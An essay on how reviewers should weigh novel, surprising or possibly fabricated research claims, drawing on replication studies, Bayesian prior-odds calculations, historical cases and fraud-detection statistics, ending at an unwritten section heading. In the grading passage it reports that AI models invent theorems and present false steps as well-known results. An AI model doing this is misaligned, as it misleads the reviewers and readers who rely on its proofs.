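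Most of this preference for novelty came from editors. Overall, reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty, and reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. Across all the journals together, though not at *Cell* alone, papers whose typical pair of cited journals was very common also had a 19.9-point advantage. The manuscripts most likely to be accepted therefore combined a few unusual pairs of journals with mostly common ones.

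Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to exclude rejected papers that they could not trace to a later publication, including about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If very novel papers are the least likely to find another publisher, the sample will make journals seem more receptive to novelty than they are. They think a severe distortion is unlikely, because novelty also predicted acceptance in a subset of *Cell* papers for which they had the original manuscripts.

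A model by Gross and Bergstrom offers an explanation for why reviewers treat novelty differently in grant proposals and finished papers. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they start out doubting it. A grant applicant has little evidence to overcome that doubt, while a finished paper has results. If the model is right, even unbiased reviewers will reject novel plans and accept novel findings, and researchers with unfamiliar work can improve their chances by including evidence that reviewers can assess before accepting the whole approach.

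### Bias or an accurate estimate of risk

A low score for a novel proposal may be correct. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, summarise earlier work by Fleming on patents, in which new combinations of technologies earned fewer citations on average but with more variation. They also describe studies of a Swiss funder and the European Research Council in which applicants with a record of novel or risky research were less likely to win grants. Those funders may have been biased, or they may have judged the risk well, since surprising scientific claims replicate less often than expected ones.

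Boudreau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that novel proposals really had worse prospects. But they ask why accurate scores would not vary more for novel proposals, since the outcomes of novel work vary more. This objection is weak because a reviewer who estimates each project's average prospects can reasonably give similar scores to projects whose results later differ widely.

Scores alone can't show whether reviewers are biased against novel proposals or are right to score them lower. Finding out requires outcomes for proposals with low scores as well as high ones, which a funder could get by funding a random sample regardless of score. The funder could then compare the success rates of novel and conventional proposals with the same score. Suppose 30% of conventional proposals with a score of 5 succeed. If 30% of novel proposals with that score also succeed, reviewers are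 calibrated and the lower average score for novel proposals is deserved. If 45% succeed, reviewers are scoring novel proposals too low, and if 15% succeed, they are scoring them too high.

Whether a reviewer looks biased depends on the outcome used to check their judgments. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers gain recognition late and that their citation advantage comes from other fields, not their own. Early citations from a paper's own field would therefore make a biased reviewer look calibrated. A funder hoping for breakthroughs would also want to compare rates of very large successes, whereas someone checking a proof needs only the share that are correct.

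### Heegner's proof

In mathematics, people can often establish later who was right. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss made a conjecture about number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the rational numbers. In some of these systems, said to have class number one, every whole number still factors into primes in only one way. Mathematicians knew of nine, and in 1934 Heilbronn and Linfoot proved there could be at most one more. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, an outsider who had spent years working in electronics, published a proof that there is no tenth.

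In 1954, Bruno Schoeneberg wrote the first of the two reviews of Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) in the database zbMATH. He described the result and added that he found the proofs incomprehensible in several places. That was a fair report of his own position, but other mathematicians came to treat the proof as wrong. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that participants at a 1963 conference reaffirmed that Heegner was incorrect. The usual complaint was that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber. He did use the conjecture in other parts of the paper, but his class-number proof did not need it.

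Interest in Heegner's proof revived after Stark published his own in 1967, two years after Heegner died. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner Points* that people had told him Heegner's paper was wrong, but that by the end of 1967 he had established that it was right. He first had to read Weber's *Algebra*, with poor German. By his account, nobody in 1952 knew that book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

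The sceptics had some good reasons. In the second zbMATH review, requested in 2011, S. J. Patterson notes that the paper is terse and uses antiquated terms, and that the older literature behind it contained mistakes. He also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have made more effort for an established colleague. The avoidable error was to treat an unread proof as refuted and then accept a specific objection without checking whether the argument depended on the disputed conjecture.

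### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a position where players traditionally thought this gave the opponent too much territory. One commentator on the English broadcast said he had thought it was a mistake, and the professional player beside him could not tell whether it was good or bad. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

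DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned to make that estimate from human games, and it estimated the chance of winning separately. A commentator has to judge both by intuition, and a move that no strong player would choose can easily seem bad. AlphaGo won the game, but a strong player can win despite a mistake, so the evidence that the move was good is less conclusive than the evidence for Heegner's proof of the class number one theorem.

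Neither case shows how often reviewers make such errors. People remember Heegner and move 37 because both were vindicated, and forget the many strange proofs and moves that were wrong.

### A theorem the grader had not heard of

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) give a more routine example in *IMProofBench*, which tests AI systems on research-level proofs. To check how reliable the marking was, they had several people grade answers to the same 43 questions from 0 to 3. Two graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second grader marked a solution wrong, not knowing that a theorem it cited exists and applies. They don't report how often this happened, but they expect it to be much rarer among the main graders, who wrote the questions and know the surrounding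 literature better. AI graders also mark valid proofs wrong.

The graders had reason to be suspicious. Schmitt and colleagues also found that models invent theorems and often present a false step as a well-known result. The hollow geometry proof in the June First Proof round relied on a theorem that the cited paper did not contain. A reviewer who does not recognise a cited result cannot tell whether it supports the proof without looking it up and checking that its conditions hold.

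### Which step fails?

A reviewer who rejects a solution should be able to name the step that fails and give a reason, such as a counterexample, a missing condition or a failed test. They should also check that the result depends on that step. The referees of the faulty heat-equation proof could do both. Heegner's critics named a real gap in the paper, but the class-number proof did not depend on it. A second reader should check the diagnosis too. Schmitt's graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a final answer was correct, but only 66.7% on whether a solution contained faulty logic.

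If the reviewer can't name a step that fails, the accurate verdict is "I cannot follow this", which is much weaker evidence against the solution than an identified error. Suppose a reviewer gets lost in 60% of correct unfamiliar solutions and 80% of failing ones. Getting lost then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, so it should lower a 50% chance that the solution works to only 43%. If the reviewer reports a specific error in 60% of failing solutions and, by mistake, in 5% of correct ones, such a report should lower the chance from 50% to about 8%.

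This doesn't oblige reviewers to approve work they cannot follow. The evaluators in Wen's programming experiment approved such work after a few tests, and they accepted many faulty programs. A reviewer who is lost can look up the cited theorem, ask the author about the step in question, find someone who knows the method, or look for an outcome check. If none of these is worth the effort, they can withhold approval, record the solution as unverified, and note where they stopped following it so that the next reader knows where to start. The grading form that Schmitt and colleagues use allows for some of this, because graders can answer "Not Sure" when asked whether a proof contains a particular kind of error. Birch read Heegner's paper even though people had told him it was wrong, but most mathematicians who heard the same thing had little reason to read it.

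## How much surprise should count against a claim

A reviewer can follow every step of a study and still find its conclusion hard to believe. For example, a psychology experiment may use a standard design and report that people can sense future events. It is reasonable for reviewers to be more suspicious of such results, because when true claims are rare, the same test lets through more false claims for each true one. How much more suspicious they should be depends on a few quantities that they can at least estimate.

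### Prior odds, power and false positives

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis set out the standard calculation in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He considers a field in which researchers test many possible relationships, such as whether a gene variant affects the risk of a disease. The prior odds, R, are the number of true relationships tested divided by the number of false ones. Power is the probability that a study detects a relationship that exists. The false positive rate, α, which researchers conventionally set at 0.05, is the probability that a study reports a relationship that doesn't exist.

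For every false relationship that the field tests, it tests R true ones. Studies of the true ones produce power × R positive findings on average, and studies of the false one produce α. The share of positive findings that are true is therefore:

power × R / (power × R + α)

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of power divided by α. With a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, a positive study has a likelihood ratio of 16, whatever the claim. The first column of percentages below is for one positive study, and the other two add a second, independent study of the same quality.

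| Prior odds R | One positive study | Second study also positive | Second study finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 96% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 72% | 3% |

The same evidence can make a claim that started at 50% almost certain and still leave one that started at 1% probably false. Ioannidis gives a more extreme example, in which researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia and about ten are truly linked. With 60% power, a positive result raises the chance that a given variant is linked twelvefold, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000.

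These figures assume that researchers report exactly what they find. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, for instance by publishing the best of several analyses or fabricating results. Bias raises the chance of a positive report from power to power + u(1 − power) for true claims, and from α to α + u(1 − α) for false ones. If u is 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7, and the table's first column becomes 85%, 36% and 5%.

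Selective reporting can do as much damage even if every study is honest. Suppose ten teams independently test a claim with prior odds of 0.1, and readers hear only that at least one team got a positive result. This is almost certain to happen if the claim is true, but it also has a 40% chance of happening if the claim is false. The probability that the claim is true is then 20%, compared with 62% after a positive result from a single team that tested it alone. Similarly, if an AI author writes many drafts and submits the most persuasive one, its persuasiveness is weaker evidence that it is correct.

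Ioannidis's title is more controversial than the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but call the argument for "most" partly circular. The model limits how much any study can count as evidence, even a meta-analysis of many trials, so its pessimistic conclusion follows partly from that assumption. The formula also gives a barely significant result the same weight as a highly significant one.

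The larger difficulty for a reviewer is that nobody can look up R. Surprise is the reviewer's rough estimate of it, which may be poor. If surprise is informative, surprising findings should fail to replicate more often than unsurprising ones.

### Surprising findings replicate less often

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the 97 that had originally reported a positive result, only 35 (36%) again produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The project also rated how surprising each original effect was, and more surprising effects tended to replicate less often (a correlation of −0.24).

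That relationship is real but modest. If half the studies had been surprising, a correlation of that size would correspond to replication rates of about 24% for the surprising studies and 48% for the rest. Being in the surprising half would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.57, enough to lower a 50% chance of replicating to 36%.

The strength of the original evidence was a slightly better guide, with a correlation of −0.33 between the original P value and replication success. (A P value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if there were no effect.) Of the original studies with P values below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with two of the 11 with values above 0.04. The original team's experience and expertise were almost unrelated to replication success.

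Differences between fields point the same way, though less clearly. Half of the effects from cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of those from social psychology did (14 of 55). Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology*, attribute this to lower prior odds in social psychology, where researchers may put more value on risky but potentially groundbreaking ideas. They don't consider research with low prior odds worse, but say it needs a stricter significance threshold or more statistical power to replicate as often.

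Wilson and Wixted's estimate of the prior odds depends on how often a replication reversed the sign of the original effect. When there is no real effect, chance should reverse the sign half the time, so a reversal rate of about 25% in social psychology would mean that half of the tested effects did not exist. *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* (2026), a critique on the blog Replication Index, points out that small real effects can also change sign when studies are noisy. If every effect were real but the studies had only about 10% power, a quarter of the signs would still reverse. Reversals alone therefore can't separate absent effects from weak ones. The Open Science Collaboration also mentions smaller original effects in social psychology and more efficient designs in cognitive psychology as ordinary causes of the gap between the fields.

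A failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false, either. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, illustrate this with a model in which R is 1 and original studies have 50% power. By Ioannidis's formula, 91% of the positive findings are true. But a study with so little power reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so published effects average 0.79 standard deviations when the true effect is 0.50. A replication team that plans for 92% power to detect the published effect has only 63% power to detect the real one, so only 58% of the positive findings replicate.

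The observed rate was 36%, so this model doesn't explain everything. Wilson and Wixted suggest that questionable practices in the original studies, imperfect replications or both explain the rest. They also warn against confusing representative findings with famous, implausible ones, such as reports of extrasensory perception. In their view, the serious problem is how psychologists came to believe the implausible findings.

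### People can partly foresee failures

If surprise carries some information, pooling many people's expectations should provide more of it. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. In a 2018 study, Colin Camerer and colleagues ran such markets before repeating 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the market prices were strongly correlated with the outcomes.

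Later results are less impressive. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier markets that found a correlation of 0.58 between prices and outcomes. In their own study of 28 classic experiments, the correlation was 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Forecasters also expected 70% of the classics to replicate when only 57% did, and in the pooled analysis they overestimated the rate by 14 percentage points. People who forecast whether published findings will replicate thus tend to be too generous, unlike the researchers who judged the unusual grant proposals described earlier, who may have been too harsh on novelty.

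Lay readers have some of this ability too. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers showed people without a psychology background plain descriptions of 27 studies (Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou discussed the research in an interview with Social Science Space). The readers predicted the outcome correctly 59% of the time, and 67% when they also saw a measure of how strong the original evidence was. The eight-point gain came from information that readers could not get from their intuition about the claim.

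Experience in forecasting may not help much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants both did better than chance at judging hurriedly produced research, with no statistically significant difference between them.

### The SCORE programme

The largest test of such forecasts is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. It started in 2019, involved 865 researchers and drew its claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. DARPA wanted something like a credit score for research findings, so that officials could tell which were safe to base policy on.

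*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims. For 151 of them (55.1%), the replication found a significant result with the same pattern as the original. For another 24 it found a significant result with the opposite pattern, and for nearly all the rest it found no significant effect. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting every paper equally gives a success rate of 49.3%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

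A reviewer could use 50% as a rough base rate for published claims in these fields. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, and practical constraints influenced which claims teams could repeat. Devezer and Buzbas (2026) object more broadly, in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not replicable" is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, that averaging over such different experiments produces a number without a stable meaning (summarised by Rubin in *Critical Metascience Roundup*). For a single claim, that is a good reason to look for a narrower comparison group. But a reviewer with no better information still needs a starting estimate, and 50% is much closer to the evidence than the 90% or so that a trusting reader might assume.

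SCORE collected human forecasts through Replication Markets, which used surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS, in which small groups discussed each claim before the organisers combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked both against 37 replications. Both methods had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%. The New York Times (2026) reports a similar figure of about three-quarters from 132 replications.

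These forecasts are useful but limited. If the markets were equally accurate on claims that replicate and claims that don't, a favourable forecast would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, compared with 16 for one more positive study with 80% power and no bias.

### Why SCORE's machine systems failed

None of the three machine systems that SCORE funded could tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones, according to Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. One system simulated a market with software traders, and the others used methods such as extracting features from papers and analysing the structure of their arguments. There had been reason to expect computers to succeed too, because Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, had trained statistical models on four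 replication projects and reported an accuracy of 70%.

The training target probably explains part of the failure. The developers had many expert judgements but limited replication outcomes, so they built the systems to predict what experts would say. Expert opinion was a proxy for replication, much as a reward model's score is a proxy for correctness. A perfect imitation of the experts would still have done well, since their forecasts were informative. But the systems matched the distribution of expert judgements only modestly, and a system can match a distribution without learning which claims should rank highest. If experts give most claims between 50% and 70%, a system that gives every claim 60% will usually be close to the experts but can't help anyone choose between claims.

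A later artificial market came close to doing this. Its final prices for 30 test claims all fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate, according to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) report that the market usually performed as well or better when human traders joined it.

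There may also be no simple set of features for a machine to learn. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that coordinated the replications, summarises an analysis of the whole programme in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, and the Center concludes that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely.

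### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to outside teams in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Each team received the text of every claim, details of its article and, where available, the effect size and P value. Teams had to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate, using any automated method, including language models.

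The organisers ranked teams by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes are expensive. Lower scores are better, and a team that answers 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

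Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of claims that replicate. Forecasters cannot change this term. Resolution measures how much replication rates differ between claims with high and low forecasts. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the actual rates, for example when only half of the claims rated at 0.8 replicate.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
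| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| All claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated fifth that replicated | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Bottom-rated fifth that replicated | 4 points fewer than the top fifth | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, the teams' AI systems scored worse than a forecast of 0.5 for every claim would have. About half the claims replicated, whether the forecast was high or low. For the second round, the teams could train on the outcomes of the first. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. That is still below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, although the claims were not the same.

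In the third round, the models still separated claims fairly well but had become overconfident. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have learned a base rate that no longer applied, since earlier rounds used replications from SCORE and the third used a separate project on health behaviour, where fewer claims replicated. It says chance may also have contributed, with only 41 claims.

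Even the good results are a little better than a user would get in practice, because the comparison uses each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known. After round 2, the Center for Open Science set a score consistently below 0.20 as the standard for practical use. A perfectly calibrated system could get close to 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups, one in which 72% replicate and one in which 28% do.

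The bottom-rated claims matter most for a reviewer thinking of rejecting on suspicion, and a third of them replicated in the second round. Using the forecasts to reject the least promising fifth would have discarded many findings that held up.

### Two claims that other laboratories settled

In April 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman, working at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese in an electron microscope and saw a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers took sharp spots as a sign that a solid's atoms repeat at regular intervals, and a theorem shows that no such arrangement can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, so the result looked impossible. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and produce a pattern with a symmetry that none of them has alone.

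Shechtman looked for twins and found none. A journal turned down an early paper, but he and three colleagues published the result in November 1984. Other laboratories made the alloy and saw the same pattern, but Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, continued to argue for twinning. By 1987, groups in France and Japan had grown specimens large enough for X-ray tests, which are more precise, and the results supported Shechtman. He received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

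The theorem was correct. These solids, now called quasicrystals, are ordered without repeating, and mathematicians already knew of tilings with that property. Crystallographers had assumed that order requires repetition, and their low prior was justified only if that assumption held.

In July 2023 a group in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Superconductors carry current without resistance, and at the time the best ones at normal pressure needed cooling to around −135 °C. The group reported a sharp drop in resistance near 104 °C and showed a sample partly floating above a magnet. Several earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity had collapsed, so doubt was reasonable. But the recipe needed only common ingredients and a furnace, and laboratories around the world started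 baking samples within days.

Some of the teams trying to reproduce LK-99 also saw partial floating or drops in resistance, which for a while seemed to support the claim. Then the chemist Prashant Jain noticed that 104 °C is the temperature at which copper sulfide, a by-product of the recipe, changes its structure. Researchers at the Institute of Physics in Beijing measured copper sulfide and found a similar drop in resistance. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity, and the crystals were insulators. Ordinary magnetism could account for the floating. The whole process took about a month.

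Sceptics had a specific ordinary explanation in each case, twinning for the alloy and eventually an impurity for LK-99. The useful tests were those that could distinguish that explanation from the surprising one. Repeating the Korean recipe couldn't do this, because every sample made that way was likely to contain the impurity, copper sulfide. The second positive result was therefore not independent of the first, in the sense used in the table above.

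Other claims take much longer to settle. In 1976 archaeologists found a camp at Monte Verde in Chile and later dated it to about 14,500 years ago, far earlier than other evidence of people in the Americas. According to The New York Times, almost 50 years passed before an independent team re-examined the site. In March 2026 that team dated the site to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, but the original researchers dispute this.

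### Asking for more evidence

A low prior mainly raises the amount of evidence a reviewer should require. To be 90% sure of a claim, the reviewer needs final odds of 9 to 1. If the prior odds are even, one well-run study with a likelihood ratio of 16 is enough, but at prior odds of 0.1 it takes two such studies, and at 0.01 it takes three. A much stricter threshold in a single study can partly replace the additional studies. At prior odds of 0.01, cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 while keeping 80% power raises the chance that a positive finding is true from 14% to 62%.

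*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) made replication the natural answer to Ioannidis, and it works better than rejecting implausible findings. Among 1,000 positive findings with prior odds of 0.01, about 138 are true. Rejecting all 1,000 as implausible loses all 138. Repeating each study once, at the same power and α, keeps about 110 of the true findings and lets through about 43 of the 862 false ones. More than a quarter of the remaining findings are still false, so a reviewer may want a third study before anyone relies on the result, but only about 150 are left to test.

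Forecasts can help people decide which claims to test first. Chandrashekar and colleagues support this use, seeing forecasts as a complement to replications rather than a substitute. A claim that is both important and doubtful should be tested sooner than one that nobody will use.

Some claims are so unlikely at the outset that even checking them isn't worth the effort. At prior odds of one in a million, two positive studies would leave the chance of truth below 0.03%, and a reviewer can reasonably use the time elsewhere. But the reviewer should not record a decision to save effort as the discovery of an error. The decision is also only as sound as the estimate of the prior, so the reviewer should be able to say which established result the claim contradicts and whether the contradiction depends on an assumption, as it did for quasicrystals.

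## Traces left by fabricated evidence

Some findings fail to replicate because somebody made up the data. Doubting surprising claims gives little protection against this, since a fabricator can invent a believable result as easily as a startling one. But genuine data has structure that nobody planned: instruments add noise, taller patients tend to be heavier, and groups chosen at random differ a little. A fabricator has to think of each of these features and imitate it, whereas collecting real data produces them automatically. These features therefore meet Spence's condition that a signal should be harder to produce for a failing submission than for a working one.

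People are bad at imitating chance. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015), the slides of a conference talk, gives the example of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a series of coin tosses to switch between heads and tails more often than it does. Reviewers can use several tests to look for such errors. Unlike questioning an author to catch a lie, these tests require only the submission, and a reviewer can apply most of them without understanding the author's method.

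### Averages that cannot occur

The simplest check is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers introduced in *The GRIM test* (2016). It needs only a reported mean and the number of people whose answers were averaged. If 25 people answer a question with whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A reported mean of 3.47 would require a total of 3.47 × 25 = 86.75. The nearest possible totals, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48, so no set of answers produces 3.47.

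The same mean is possible if each person's score is the average of three questions, because there are then 75 whole-number answers, and a total of 260 gives 3.47 after rounding. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. Ages recorded in fractions of a year cause similar false alarms.

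GRIM also loses power as samples grow. With 25 participants, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so an arbitrary wrong mean has a 25% chance of passing. With 75 participants the chance is 75%, and with 100 or more nearly any mean passes.

Brown and Heathers could test 71 of the 260 recent psychology articles they looked through, and 36 of those 71 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and got enough information to check nine. All nine had reporting problems, mostly ordinary mistakes such as miscounted participants or a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. The other twelve may be different, because authors who invented their data have the most reason not to share it.

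When an article reports an impossible mean, recalculating its statistical test from the reported means can help distinguish a typing error from fabrication. If the author mistyped the mean, the recalculated result will not match the published one, which software computed from the real data. If the two match exactly, the author may have calculated the published result from invented means.

### Groups that are too similar or too different

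In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. The groups' average age, weight and so on should therefore differ before treatment by about as much as chance would produce. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, based a test on this. For each characteristic, the reviewer takes every group's mean, standard deviation and size, and calculates a P value, the chance that random allocation alone would produce a difference at least that large. These P values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean that the groups are suspiciously alike, and too many near 0 mean that they are suspiciously different. To combine k of them, the reviewer converts each to a z-score (its position on a normal curve) and calculates:

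combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Suppose ten characteristics each have a P value of 0.9. One such value is unremarkable, since chance gives one at least that high a tenth of the time. Each corresponds to a z-score of 1.28. If the ten are independent, the combined z is 4.05, and chance would produce groups this similar only about once in 40,000 trials. If their z-scores have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the combined z falls to 1.9, which chance would produce about once in 34 trials.

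Fabricators often make the groups too similar because they want the trial to look well run. Barnett (2023) writes in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* that this avoids suspicion during peer review but raises it afterwards. In 2012 Carlisle tested trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii for this, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers.

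An extreme result can come from error rather than fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used the test on PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, and got a probability below 1 in 10²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but the cause was faulty allocation of some participants, not deceit. The probability was good evidence that allocation had not been fully random, but it could not show why.

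Reporting errors can also produce extreme results. Some authors print the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, in a column labelled as the standard deviation. This makes ordinary differences between groups look enormous. In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) estimated how much such problems matter by applying Carlisle's test to 568 trials that a medical database had indexed in February 2022. By chance, 10% of trials should fall in the most extreme tenth of results, but 26.2% did, most of them because the groups were too different. Allowing for mix-ups between the two measures reduced this to 20.6%. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all characteristics would instead reduce it to 17.1%, and a correlation of 0.8 would remove the excess altogether. Klang and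 Olsson think correlations are unlikely to be that high in general, so some of the trials probably did have problems with randomisation. But because the test singles out a quarter of ordinary published trials, reviewers can treat an extreme result only as a reason to investigate further.

### Leading digits

Benford's law concerns the first digits of numbers. In many collections of data, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is:

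P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern in town populations. A town of 10,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 90,000 needs to grow by only 11% to reach 100,000 and start with a 1. Populations therefore spend much more time starting with 1 than with 9. Someone inventing populations may use the nine first digits too evenly.

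Benford's law applies best to numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, with many small values and a few large ones, such as river lengths. It doesn't apply to the first digits of human heights, to answers on a seven-point scale, to assigned numbers such as patient identifiers, or to measurements that the experimenter cut off at a maximum. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) recommends at least 200 values. But genuine data follows the law only approximately, so with thousands of values even a trivial deviation becomes statistically significant.

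Eckhartt and Ruxton tried Benford's law on five data sets about animal behaviour, two from retracted papers and three from similar, unquestioned papers. A test that compares the average digit with its expected value flagged both retracted papers and none of the others. A test of all nine digit frequencies also flagged one of the unquestioned papers, and a one-sided test flagged none of the five. Five data sets are too few to estimate error rates, but the result evidently depends on which test is used, so a reviewer should choose the test before looking at the data. Second digits may be more revealing than first digits, because some fabricators produce plausible first digits by intuition and neglect the rest.

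### Copied rows and repeated noise

A spreadsheet with a row for every patient gives a fabricator thousands of chances to make a mistake, far more than summary figures do. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal he helped edit. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials that came with patient-level spreadsheets (44%), but in only six of the other 373 (2%). The journal had asked for spreadsheets mainly from authors who had aroused suspicion and, later, from countries that submitted many trials, so 44% isn't an estimate for medical research as a whole. Carlisle also relied on his own judgement, and his "false" trials include some with honest errors.

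The false data included duplicated rows and columns. In one trial that the journal had already published, Carlisle found copied blocks among 536 rows, but only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. He had edited that paper through five revisions without asking for the spreadsheet, and analysing the spreadsheet took him more than 24 hours. False data in another trial could be detected without a spreadsheet, because all 32 proportions it reported, such as 26 patients out of 100, had even numerators. If odd and even numerators are equally likely, the chance of that is about one in four billion.

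Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the later part of the same period. The journal's investigators had found 35 of them fatally flawed, and had patient-level data for all 35. The flawed trials tended to have fewer authors, and all were run at a single centre, but Bramley and colleagues found nothing else that reliably distinguished them. Reviewers who see only the manuscript will probably miss most such trials.

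In physics, the equivalent of a copied row is repeated noise. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of spectacular results, including transistors made from single molecules, that other laboratories struggled to reproduce. In 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical noise. Two devices can follow the same curve if the same physics governs both, but the small random deviations from it should never match.

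Schön said he had submitted the wrong graph by mistake, which could explain one duplicate. A committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford then examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. In some cases Schön had used the same data for different experiments, and in others the data was smoother than real measurements could be. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw files. Sohn and McEuen only had to determine whether two sets of random errors could be the same, not whether a single molecule could work as a transistor.

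### Returns without bad months

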